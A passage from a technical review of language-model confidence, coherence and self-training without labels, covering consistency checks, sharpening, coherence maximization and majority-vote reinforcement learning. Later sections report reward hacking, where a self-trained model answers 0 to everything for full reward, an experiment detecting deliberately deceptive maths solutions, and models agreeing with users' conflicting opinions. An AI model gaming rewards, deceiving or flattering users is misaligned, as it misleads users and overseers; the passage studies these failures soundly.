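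Sampling error probably accounts for some of the 31% too. If the model's true probability for its favourite answer were 0.7 on both questions, two sets of 16 samples would give the easier question the lower estimate about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue against this explanation because differences between rewordings grew when they took more samples, but that is evidence about invariance, not this test. The 31% therefore probably overstates the incoherence. The sums near 6 are stronger evidence because neither problem affects them.

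On smaller samples from five other models, the violation rate ranged from 14% for a small Llama model to 40% for a larger one. The standard errors imply that only about 14 to 40 questions counted for each model, so these differences are weak evidence of which model is more coherent.

### Does better calibration make a model more coherent?

Matta and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that common ways of improving calibration leave structural violations unchanged. They compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained further on human preferences between answers. With the further training, the calibration gap for agreement fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but the gap on two-step questions grew by 15%. The chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one also fell, from 59% to 50%, so the better-calibrated model ranked them no better than chance.

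Asking a smaller Llama model to think step by step improved both calibration and coherence. The calibration gap fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and the two-step gap from 0.244 to 0.144. Invariance hardly changed, as the average difference between rewordings fell only from 0.498 to 0.488. Better calibration can therefore come with better or worse probabilistic coherence, depending on how developers improve calibration.

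In another version of the paper, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues add a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation. It uses four templates for related questions and penalises a model when its confidences are open to a Dutch book. They report that it improves structural coherence more than training on the Brier score with labelled answers, even on questions unlike those in training.

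A method that trains directly for coherence has an obvious advantage when methods are compared on coherence, and the result doesn't show that it makes answers more accurate. The method would never penalize Otto. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) derives similar penalties from de Finetti's theorem and recommends them as a complement to other training signals, since coherence doesn't determine which goal a model pursues. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, point out that a model can also avoid contradicting itself by declining to say whether a statement or its negation follows.

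### Using incoherence as a warning

Incoherence can also help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) starts from the idea that language models tend to accept any claim put to them about subjects they have little information about. In its method, a model generates rival answers and rates its confidence in each one separately. The method then divides the model's confidence in the original answer by the total.

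Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its own answer and 0.7 and 0.4 to two rivals. These sum to 2, so dividing by the total gives a corrected confidence of 0.45. If the rivals had received 0.05 each, the total would have been 1 and the confidence would have stayed at 0.9. Asking about each answer separately matters because a model shown them together can use arithmetic to make its numbers sum to 1.

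In these experiments, the models' answers were more often correct when their confidences were coherent, and dividing each confidence by their total improved calibration. This benefit depends on the models' tendency to accept rival claims more readily when they have less relevant information. It doesn't follow from the laws of probability, as exposure to a Dutch book does.

### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

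Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether coherence could predict accuracy before the outcomes were known. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They combined these into groups of related questions for ten coherence checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1.

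They scored each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's forecasts. If a model gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the score is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but those forecasts score 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Vera's 0.3 and 0.5 on an A-day score 0.043.

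The more consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks, including the check that P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B). Other checks were only weakly related to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

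Results may differ between checks partly because some checks are easier to pass. A forecaster who always says 0.5 passes seven of the ten, including the check on negations. She fails the check on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability can pass that check only if the probability is 0 or 1.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make forecasts more accurate by making them more consistent. For each question, their program, ArbitrageForecaster, generated related questions and adjusted the model's forecasts until nobody could profit from the differences between them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not on other checks, and they didn't become more accurate.

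This is consistent with de Finetti's theorem, which guarantees a lower total error over all the related questions but not a better forecast for the original one. The guaranteed reduction is also small. If the forecasts are 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, total squared error is guaranteed to fall by only 0.005.

More consistent models may also be more accurate because a third factor, such as general ability, improves both. Making one model's forecasts consistent doesn't give it that ability, which would explain why doing so failed to improve accuracy. Consistency can still help researchers compare models on distant events. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts for 2028, which researchers can use years before the outcomes are known and they can calculate a Brier score.

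### Generating an answer and judging it

Many automated systems have a model check its own answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured whether models apply a concept the same way when producing an answer and when checking it. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether the result had that property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer the new question. Some models answered the original question correctly and rewrote it successfully, but then picked another option when answering the new one.

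Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 12 consistency tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts and 3,951 test cases in all. The scores are adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency. Models averaged 0.89 when asked to produce a valid example of a concept and then judge it. On a test with deliberately incomplete explanations, they averaged −0.08, slightly worse than chance. The results were fairly repeatable. When the researchers ran 200 cases five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most common result for that case.

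They then compared consistency with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This comparison did not test whether a model could catch a mistake when reviewing an answer. The analysis covered 440 combinations of model and medical concept, and adjusted for each model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions.

The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. A consistency score 0.3 higher was associated with about 40% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. This association is significant at the 5% level after accounting for correlation between results from the same model (p = 0.036), but it is based on only ten models. Within a single model, how consistently it applied a concept was not significantly associated with how many mistakes it made on that concept (p = 0.66).

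Coherence and accuracy therefore diverged across these models, whereas Paleka and colleagues found them correlated. The two studies measure different kinds of coherence. Paleka and colleagues test whether a forecaster gives compatible probabilities to different events, while these tests mostly check whether a model approves what it has just produced. A model that tends to answer "yes" will score well even if it understands a concept poorly. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from consistency.

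The link with medical mistakes became much weaker without the test in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Many of those mistakes were omissions, such as advice that pointed in the right direction but left out a safety warning. A model that accepts incomplete explanations may therefore seem consistent for the same reason that it gives incomplete advice. This explanation is plausible, but the study is observational and can't establish it.

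### Reasoning towards the first answer

A model's beliefs can also change while it reasons about a question. By the expected-belief rule, which statisticians call the martingale property, a reasoner shouldn't be able to predict which way her belief will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether a model's starting belief predicts the change. They fit the line

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\,b_{\text{before}} + c,$$

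where M is the Martingale Score. Under the rule, M should be about 0. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. For example, with M = 0.1 and no average change at a belief of 0.5, a belief of 0.9 rises to 0.94 on average and a belief of 0.1 falls to 0.06. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasts of real events, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. They used GPT-4o to estimate the belief expressed at each step of the models' reasoning. Its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human judges on small samples.

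With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling models to think critically hardly helped. The average score over all experiments was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. The pattern didn't appear when two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from 0.

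A positive score doesn't always mean the reasoning is bad. If events that a model first gives a 60% chance actually happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise its forecasts, and the score will be positive. A model might also begin with cautious wording and end with a firm conclusion without changing its underlying probability. Random errors by the judge are a less likely explanation, because if the judge overestimates a starting belief, it underestimates the later rise, which lowers the score.

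In forecasting, coherence over time and accuracy moved together. Values of M further from 0 went with worse Brier scores, including in analyses that controlled for differences such as the model and its instructions. For step-by-step reasoning, the fitted Brier score when M was 0 was slightly better than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 every time. When M was 0.04, it was worse than 0.25. He et al. did not establish the same link for decisions on papers.

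### Revising an answer again and again

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied models that repeatedly revise their answers without any training between rounds. The model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, and uses the feedback to answer again. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained for reasoning, on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten ranges of confidence.

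Both models became more overconfident. By the fifth round, answers given with high confidence were right less often than in the first. With simple instructions, the reasoning model's accuracy fell slightly at first and then rose, while Llama's generally fell. Both models were most accurate when they wrote out longer chains of reasoning. The reasoning model became more accurate without becoming better calibrated.

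Double counting is one likely reason for the overconfidence, if the model becomes more confident each time it approves its own answer. Huang and colleagues point instead to self-bias, a model's tendency to favour its own earlier output, which could produce the same effect. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also tried correcting the confidence by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores for the possible answers by a number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. A separate network, trained on other data to match confidence to accuracy, set the number.

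The timing of the correction affected both calibration and accuracy. Huang and colleagues say in their abstract that correcting after every round worked best, but their detailed results and conclusion favour a single correction after the last round. Correcting only at the start left a high calibration error, especially for Llama, because later revisions changed the model's confidence again, and correcting after every round also left a fairly high error. For the reasoning model, however, correcting at the start gave the most accurate answers, though not the best-calibrated confidence.

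## Why can training a model on its own agreement make it more accurate?

One of the two models that repeatedly revised their own answers became more accurate but also more overconfident. Training a model on its own answers can have the same two effects. Both effects can come from moving probability onto the answers the model already favours.

### Sharpening a hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. On the other 40 it gives the right answer with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.2. If the model samples one answer to each question, it gets 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.3 = 48 right on average. If it samples many answers to each question and takes the most common, it gets 60 right, because the right answer is the most common one on only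 the first 60 questions.

Now train the model until it always gives its most common answer. A single sample then gets 60 right. The model gains 24 right answers on the first group and loses the 12 that it used to get by luck on the second. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. (This is Audrey Huang's group, not the Huang and colleagues who studied repeated revision.)

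Training methods usually penalise a model for moving too far from where it started, so sharpening is often partial. If the reward is the logarithm of the original model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result raises each original probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales them all so that they sum to 1. Setting β = 1 squares the probabilities before rescaling, and β = 1/4 raises them to the fifth power.

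| Model | One sample right | Majority vote right | Mean confidence in top answer | Brier score of that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 60% | 0.56 | 0.196 |
| Squared | 51% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.230 |
| Fifth power | 56% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.346 |
| Fully sharpened | 60% | 60% | 1 | 0.400 |

The majority vote is right on 60% of questions throughout, so training hasn't given the model the answer to any question that a vote would have missed. It has made one sample as good as a large vote, which is useful because drawing many samples takes time and money.

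The Brier score doubles because the model's resolution drops from 0.24 to 0, even though its calibration error falls from 0.196 to 0.16. Before training, its top answer was right whenever its confidence was 0.6 and wrong whenever its confidence was 0.5. Anyone with a record of its answers could have relabelled those two numbers and known which answers were right. After full sharpening, every answer has a confidence of 1, so no relabelling can separate the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones.

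Sharpening helps only if the model's most common answer is right often enough. With these probabilities, if that answer were right on fewer than 43 of the 100 questions, training would lower single-sample accuracy.

### Why a model may not give its own best answer

Finding a model's most probable response is easy when the answers are single words, but much harder when the response is a page of working. Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, and the common shortcut, greedy decoding, takes the most probable next word at each step. Suppose the first word is "Let" with probability 0.6 or "Since" with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.4 after "Let" and 0.9 after "Since". Greedy decoding starts with "Let", so its response has probability at most 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it misses a response starting with "Since" that has probability 0.4 × 0.9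 = 0.36.

Finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. Huang and colleagues suggest that this gap is one source of a model's "hidden knowledge". On their account, the gain from self-training is computational, like working out the factors of 8,633, so it is compatible with the data-processing inequality. They also prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response once its probability is above a half, because every opening part of that response is then more probable than all the alternatives combined. Training therefore doesn't need to sharpen a model completely for greedy decoding to find that response.

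One of their methods draws several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability under the original model, and trains on the responses kept. It can only keep a response that it has drawn. Ten draws will almost always include the most probable response if its probability is 0.5, but if its probability is 0.001, it takes about 2,300 draws to have a 90% chance of including it. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty by averaging 1/p over all prompts, where p is the probability of the top response. The average is 1.8 in the example of 100 questions. They prove that any method that only samples from the original model and reads off probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows nearly in proportion to this average. Methods that deliberately explore responses the original model rarely produces can sometimes do better.

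These theorems don't show that sharpening makes a model more accurate, because a model counts as sharpened if it nearly always gives its own most probable response, whether that response is right or wrong. The evidence for a link to accuracy is empirical. In tests with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the most probable one, which often beat greedy decoding. On competition mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. Training on the selected responses also improved performance in the cases they tried.

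A model's most probable response may not contain its most common answer. Suppose three different lines of reasoning lead to "12", each with probability 0.2, and a single one leads to "14" with probability 0.3. The most probable response gives 14, but 12 wins a majority vote because its total probability is 0.6. Sharpening a model towards its likely responses can therefore push it in a different direction from training it on majority votes, even though both methods rely only on the model's own outputs.

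### Letting answers correct one another

Sharpening can't correct the 40 wrong favourites, because it treats each question separately. A method that considers many questions together sometimes can. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model gives a probability of 0.3 that a person uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining 0.7 is divided equally among four combinations: mustard or something else on the burger, with ketchup or something else on the fries. Taken separately, mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries each have a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.3 for mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, since each of the others has a probability of only 0.175. Considering the two questions together therefore makes mayonnaise the favourite answer to both.

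Internal Coherence Maximization, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to labels such as "correct" and "incorrect". The search begins with a few randomly labelled examples. At each step it takes another example, puts the labelled ones in the model's prompt, and gives the new example the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then resolves any contradictions, such as two solutions to one problem both being labelled "correct" when their final answers differ. The score of a set of labels rises with the probability of each label given all the others and falls with the number of contradictions. The search keeps changes that raise the score. It also keeps some that lower it, though less often as it goes on, so that it can recover from a bad start.

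The rule about contradictions matters because labels can predict one another without being accurate. For example, if every solution is labeled "correct", each label is easy to predict from the rest.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels that the search produced. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct labels, both at checking solutions to school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on human raters' labels at judging which of two chatbot replies is better. People disagree about what makes a reply helpful, so a model's summary of what people generally prefer may well be more consistent than the judgments of many individual raters.

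The method failed when the desired labels didn't match a concept that was prominent in the pretrained model. In one test, Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers poems that mention the sun. The search did no better than chance, because nothing in the model distinguishes that preference from the many others possible. They also found the method hard to use with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into one prompt.

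### Short descriptions and repeated resampling

Qiu and colleagues set out to explain why such methods work. Their measure, joint predictability, predicts each answer only from the ones before it, whereas Internal Coherence Maximization predicts each answer from all the others. This difference affects whether the measure can distinguish a set of true labels from its opposite.

The most jointly predictable set of answers is also the one with the shortest description, given what the model already knows. By a standard result in information theory, the best code for a message of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The pair with mayonnaise on both foods takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Answers that follow a general pattern take fewer bits to describe than a list of unrelated exceptions, so favoring joint predictability is a version of the old preference for simple theories.

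A computer can't compare every possible set of answers, because even 100 yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets. Qiu and colleagues instead use Gibbs sampling, a classic method that starts with any set of answers. It picks one question at random, removes its answer, and draws a new one from the model's probabilities given all the remaining answers, then repeats this with another question. If the model's conditional probabilities fit together as the laws of probability require, and every combination of answers can be reached, the process visits each set in proportion to its joint probability. Raising the conditional probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescaling them makes it visit the most predictable sets more often.

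Debate between two copies of a model is a special case with only two questions: why a claim is right and why it is wrong. Each side rewrites its argument after seeing the other's. The convergence theorem guarantees that the two arguments will come to fit each other, but not that the better-supported side will win.

Even with perfect probabilities, choosing the most jointly predictable set of answers doesn't always maximise the share that are correct, although it can improve on a poor starting point. In the sauce example, answering "mayonnaise" twice is more likely to be entirely right than answering "mustard" and "ketchup", but it gets an average of 0.6 answers right rather than 0.7.

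### What the theory proves

The main guarantee concerns a learner who does have some correct labels. Let L be the length in bits of a full set of answers, and let N be the number of randomly chosen questions with known answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set of answers satisfies

$$\big|\text{accuracy on all questions} - \text{accuracy on the } N \text{ labelled ones}\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

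With 10,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies can differ by at most about 10 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits to describe, and about 32 points for one that takes 1,000. So a short description that fits the known answers is unlikely to fit them by luck. But this formula guarantees nothing about a short description that nobody has compared with known answers.

A description's length depends on the choice of prior probabilities. In a second theorem, Qiu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the accuracy of a learner who balances fit to the labels against description length. The bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process.

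The theorem covers only very unlucky outcomes, and the method maximises a lower limit on accuracy rather than accuracy itself. Another method could do better in ordinary cases, and the paper reports no experiment comparing its method with the alternatives.

Self-improvement without labels also relies on the conjecture that maximising joint predictability alone, starting from a trained model, is equivalent to balancing fit against length, provided that the number of new questions is chosen well. The supporting argument assumes that a model's total training loss is roughly proportional to its number of errors, and that averages over questions converge as the number of questions grows. Qiu and colleagues prove neither assumption in general. They also warn that too many new questions from a narrow subject can overwhelm what the model learned in training.

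### Where the outside information comes from

The part of the theory that best explains the gains is a simple identity. For a learner who follows Bayes's rule exactly,

$$P(\text{answers} \mid \text{text})\,P(\text{text}) = P(\text{text} \mid \text{answers})\,P(\text{answers}),$$

where "text" is everything it read in pretraining. Since the text is fixed, the answers that the trained learner finds most predictable are those that are simple in themselves and also make the text most probable. Searching for coherent answers is then an indirect way of checking them against the training text.

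Suppose a model assigns two sets of answers equal probability before it reads a text, and the text is eight times as probable given the first set as given the second. After reading it, the model scores the first set 3 bits higher. A model that has read nothing and gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question scores every set of 100 answers at −100 bits, so maximising coherence would be no better than guessing. Searching for the most coherent set adds no evidence about the world, and any advantage it has comes from the people who wrote the text.

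Real models only approximate this learner, and the order of examples in a prompt affects their probabilities. Qiu and colleagues found some sign that the choice of prior matters. They computed how predictable the answers of eight chatbots were under models from the Qwen3 family, and compared this with the chatbots' ratings in a public contest where users vote for the better reply. As the Qwen3 models grew larger, the match improved most for models with only pretraining, less for models trained on reasoning tasks, and least for models trained further on human preferences. This is only suggestive, because the comparison covered just eight chatbots and used votes as a proxy for truth.

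In a second experiment, on deception, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to mathematics problems and, when told to, convincing but incorrect ones. A much smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each alone. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable related solutions became when the small model read them together, and the honest ones scored higher. This result is striking because the small model couldn't follow the mathematics. However, the measure may not catch deception that nobody requested, and a fairer comparison would also have included the small model's verdict on each solution.

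### A small model and a hundred problems

The main test of resampling used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Each run used 100 problems and lasted 40 rounds. In each round, the prompt included a random quarter of the problems with the model's current answers as examples, and the model answered the rest again. The model's parameters never changed, and the prompts never included the answer key. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The gains were smaller in three other groups of runs that used larger shares of the problems as examples, falling to 2.9 percentage points when the share was 85%.

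Qiu and colleagues also report a peak of 45.9%, which averages the best round of each run. This overestimates what the method achieves, because picking the best round requires the answer key and favors lucky rounds. Suppose a model's true accuracy stayed at 35.6% and each round were an independent test of 100 problems. Scores would vary by about 5 points, and the best of 40 rounds would average about 46% by luck alone. Real rounds are not independent, so luck probably explains less than that, but the final-round figure is still the safer estimate.

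The improvement extends to new problems. In another set of runs, accuracy on 200 problems that never entered the prompt rose from 30.5% to 38.1%. Accuracy on the original 100 rose from 23.3% to 44.9% in those runs, nine points higher than in the first experiment, although Qiu and colleagues describe the set-up as the same and don't explain the difference. Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with its own prompts. Much of the gain may therefore come from an existing ability that a better prompt would also have brought out.

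The simplest form of resampling, in which the model drew new answers only from the current examples, was unstable. Some runs suffered mode collapse, settling on a narrow set of answers that predicted one another well but were often wrong. Results also varied much more between runs. Qiu and colleagues reduced the collapses by drawing each new answer from the current examples half the time and from the starting context the other half. Similar collapses can reverse the early gains in training, where a penalty for moving away from the original model reduces them in much the same way.

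A different experiment shows how answers can become more predictable without becoming more accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, over 2,048 rounds of resampling. The scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". A shared style makes each answer easier to predict from the rest, whatever their content. Qiu and colleagues note that they chose the set-up where the effect was clearest, and that two others gave less consistent results.

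### What if true and false change places?

One objection to all these methods is that a set of labels and its exact opposite may be equally consistent. If "it rained" is labeled true and "it did not rain" is labeled false, swapping the labels still leaves one true and one false.

The objection applies directly to a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and recorded the model's internal activations for both. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to turn the activations into probabilities $p_{yes}$ and $p_{no}$ by minimising

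$$\big(p_{yes} + p_{no} - 1\big)^2 + \min(p_{yes},\, p_{no})^2 .$$

The first term of the loss penalizes probabilistic incoherence, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The loss is 0.01 whether a probe gives 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, so Burns and colleagues needed some outside information to decide which side meant "true". With that information, their probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' ordinary answers, across six models and ten sets of questions.

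The method has a more serious problem than needing one bit of outside information. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a 2023 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, proved that the loss can be zero for a probe that tracks any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, suppose we add the word "banana" to half the questions at random and "shed" to the rest. A probe can give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement 0 after "banana", and do the reverse after "shed". Its loss is zero because its two probabilities always sum to 1 and it is always certain, but its output has nothing to do with which answer is correct.

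Farquhar and colleagues also found that this happens in practice. When they added such words to film reviews, the probes often learned to detect the words instead of whether the review was favourable. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often learned to detect her opinion instead. The method found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, whether or not that feature was truth.

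Richer constraints can break the symmetry between true and false. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. Swapping all three labels makes A false, B true and "A and B" true, which is a contradiction. Swapping labels also fails with three different answers to one mathematics problem, because at most one can be correct and the swap would make at least two correct. But the rules for ranking chatbot replies don't break the symmetry, because a reversed ranking is still consistent.

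The pretrained model also breaks the symmetry, because it has already learned what "true" means. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to the person labelling some statements using "true" and "false" normally, and 1% to the person having swapped them. In either case, it predicts that nine labels in ten will follow the convention. Ten labels that all match the model's own judgements are then 99 times as probable as the same ten reversed, an advantage of 6.6 bits. With 1,000 labels the advantage is still 6.6 bits, because the reversed labels are harder to predict only until the model has inferred which convention applies.

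Internal Coherence Maximization predicts each label from all the others, which removes nearly all of that advantage. The other nine labels already reveal the convention, so each label has a probability of about 0.9 in both sets. In this example, only the joint measure scores the true labels higher. Even with that measure, a search that changes one label at a time may never cross from one set to the other, because the mixed sets in between are very improbable, so where the search starts can matter as much as what it maximises.

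Qiu and colleagues address the broader worry that a search might settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model gives low scores from the start to falsehoods that conflict with its training data. They add that the truth need not be the model's most likely answer to every question, as long as the full set of true answers is more predictable than an average set drawn from the model. That condition seems too weak, since a search for the most predictable set could still choose a set containing a popular falsehood if it is more predictable than the true one. They also say that, historically, conflict with "new, incoming observations" has usually exposed false ideologies. Such observations are external evidence, which a search among existing answers doesn't provide.

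### Consistency as a general training target

These objections count against using consistency as the only guide to truth, but it may still be a good part of a larger training process. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this use on the grounds that developers normally reward each response separately, and so miss faults that show up only when responses are compared. Suppose one user writes that the flavouring MSG is harmful, another writes that it is safe, and a model agrees with both. Either reply might earn a good rating alone, but comparing them shows that at least one is wrong and that the model is adopting its users' opinions.

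One proposal is to specify how a model's answers to related questions should fit together, and to penalize the model when they don't. Paraphrases of a question should get the same answer. In other cases, a change in one answer should change another. For example, a model that learns a new fact should stop asserting statements that contradict it. Checking whether two responses conflict is often easier than writing a good response, so models can do much of the checking themselves. This makes it possible to find errors on subjects where nobody has labelled the right answers.

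The penalty detects the conflict about MSG but doesn't indicate which reply to change. A model that agrees with everyone is right in one of the two conversations. After training for consistency, it will be right in both or in neither, so average accuracy improves only if the model settles on the correct answer more than half the time. As with sharpening, that depends on what the model learned from its training text.

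Pres and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a model could avoid every contradiction by becoming too cautious to say anything useful. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary rewards for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model may move from its pretrained version. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they leave open when training for consistency would make a model too rigid. They also count calibration as a kind of consistency, though a model can't check it without correct answers from outside.

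## Why does the improvement from self-training often reverse?

In the example of 100 questions, sharpening raised a model's accuracy from 48% to 60%, where it leveled off. Real training runs often end worse. A model trained to agree with itself may improve for several hundred steps and then lose its gains, sometimes getting almost every question wrong, while its answers become more consistent with each other.

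### One step of majority-vote training

Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the method in 2025 as TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the questions it is about to be tested on, without seeing the answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed nearly the same procedure at about the same time. One step goes as follows:

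1. Take a batch of questions and sample several responses to each from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions and 32 responses per question.
2. Read off the final answer of each response, and make the most frequent answer the pseudo-label.
3. Give a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model's parameters once, making responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

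Each training step takes new votes from the model updated in the previous step. Suppose 20 of the 32 responses to a question end in "7" and 12 end in "9". Each "7" gets a reward of 1 and each "9" gets 0. The average is 0.625, so each "7" is 0.375 above average and each "9" is 0.625 below it. The update makes "7" more likely, whether or not it is right. If all 32 responses agree, they all get the average reward, and the question adds nothing to the update.

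A wrong pseudo-label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and four wrong answers have 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15. If the most probable answer becomes the pseudo-label, the 60% of responses that give the other three wrong answers rightly receive a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". But once the most probable wrong answer reaches a probability of 0.9, at most 10% of the rewards can be correct.

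### Early gains and a later collapse

The early gains are large. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, from 33.1% to 52.3% on problems from the easier AMC, and from 59.1% to 80.4% on MATH-500. Training on the same problems with the correct answers as labels gave 62.7%, 82.6% and 90.8%, respectively. These figures are a ceiling, since a model that trains on the answers to its own test can memorise them.

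Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competitions that weren't in the training data. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as at the start, whichever set it had trained on. With two of the sets, it did about as well as a model that had trained on correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. With self-training, accuracy on the test competitions at first rose as quickly as it did with training on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on correct answers finally reached, and then fell, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. Accuracy fell similarly when self-training continued beyond two passes through one of the other sets.

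As accuracy fell, the rewards jumped and the model's probabilities moved sharply away from those of the original model. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

### Full marks for answering 0

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. At step 846, the model was asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. It correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and a resisting one, it derived the right formula and again answered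 0. Every sampled response to both questions gave 0 as the final answer, so all of them earned the full reward.

This model could evidently still do the science, but it had learned that its final answer should match its other final answers, and an answer of 0 always matched. A year earlier, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that answering "0" to every mathematics problem would make a majority vote useless as a check.

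Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a collapse. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes and soon reached its upper limit, while accuracy levelled off at around step 125. This is expected from the update rule, because unanimous votes no longer change the model. Yang and colleagues therefore see the growing agreement as a major reason why training achieves so little, and reject Zuo and colleagues' more favourable view of lucky hits.

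### What rewarding confidence does

The majority vote is one of many rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort them into two families. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is Bingxiang He's group, not the He and colleagues who devised the Martingale Score.)

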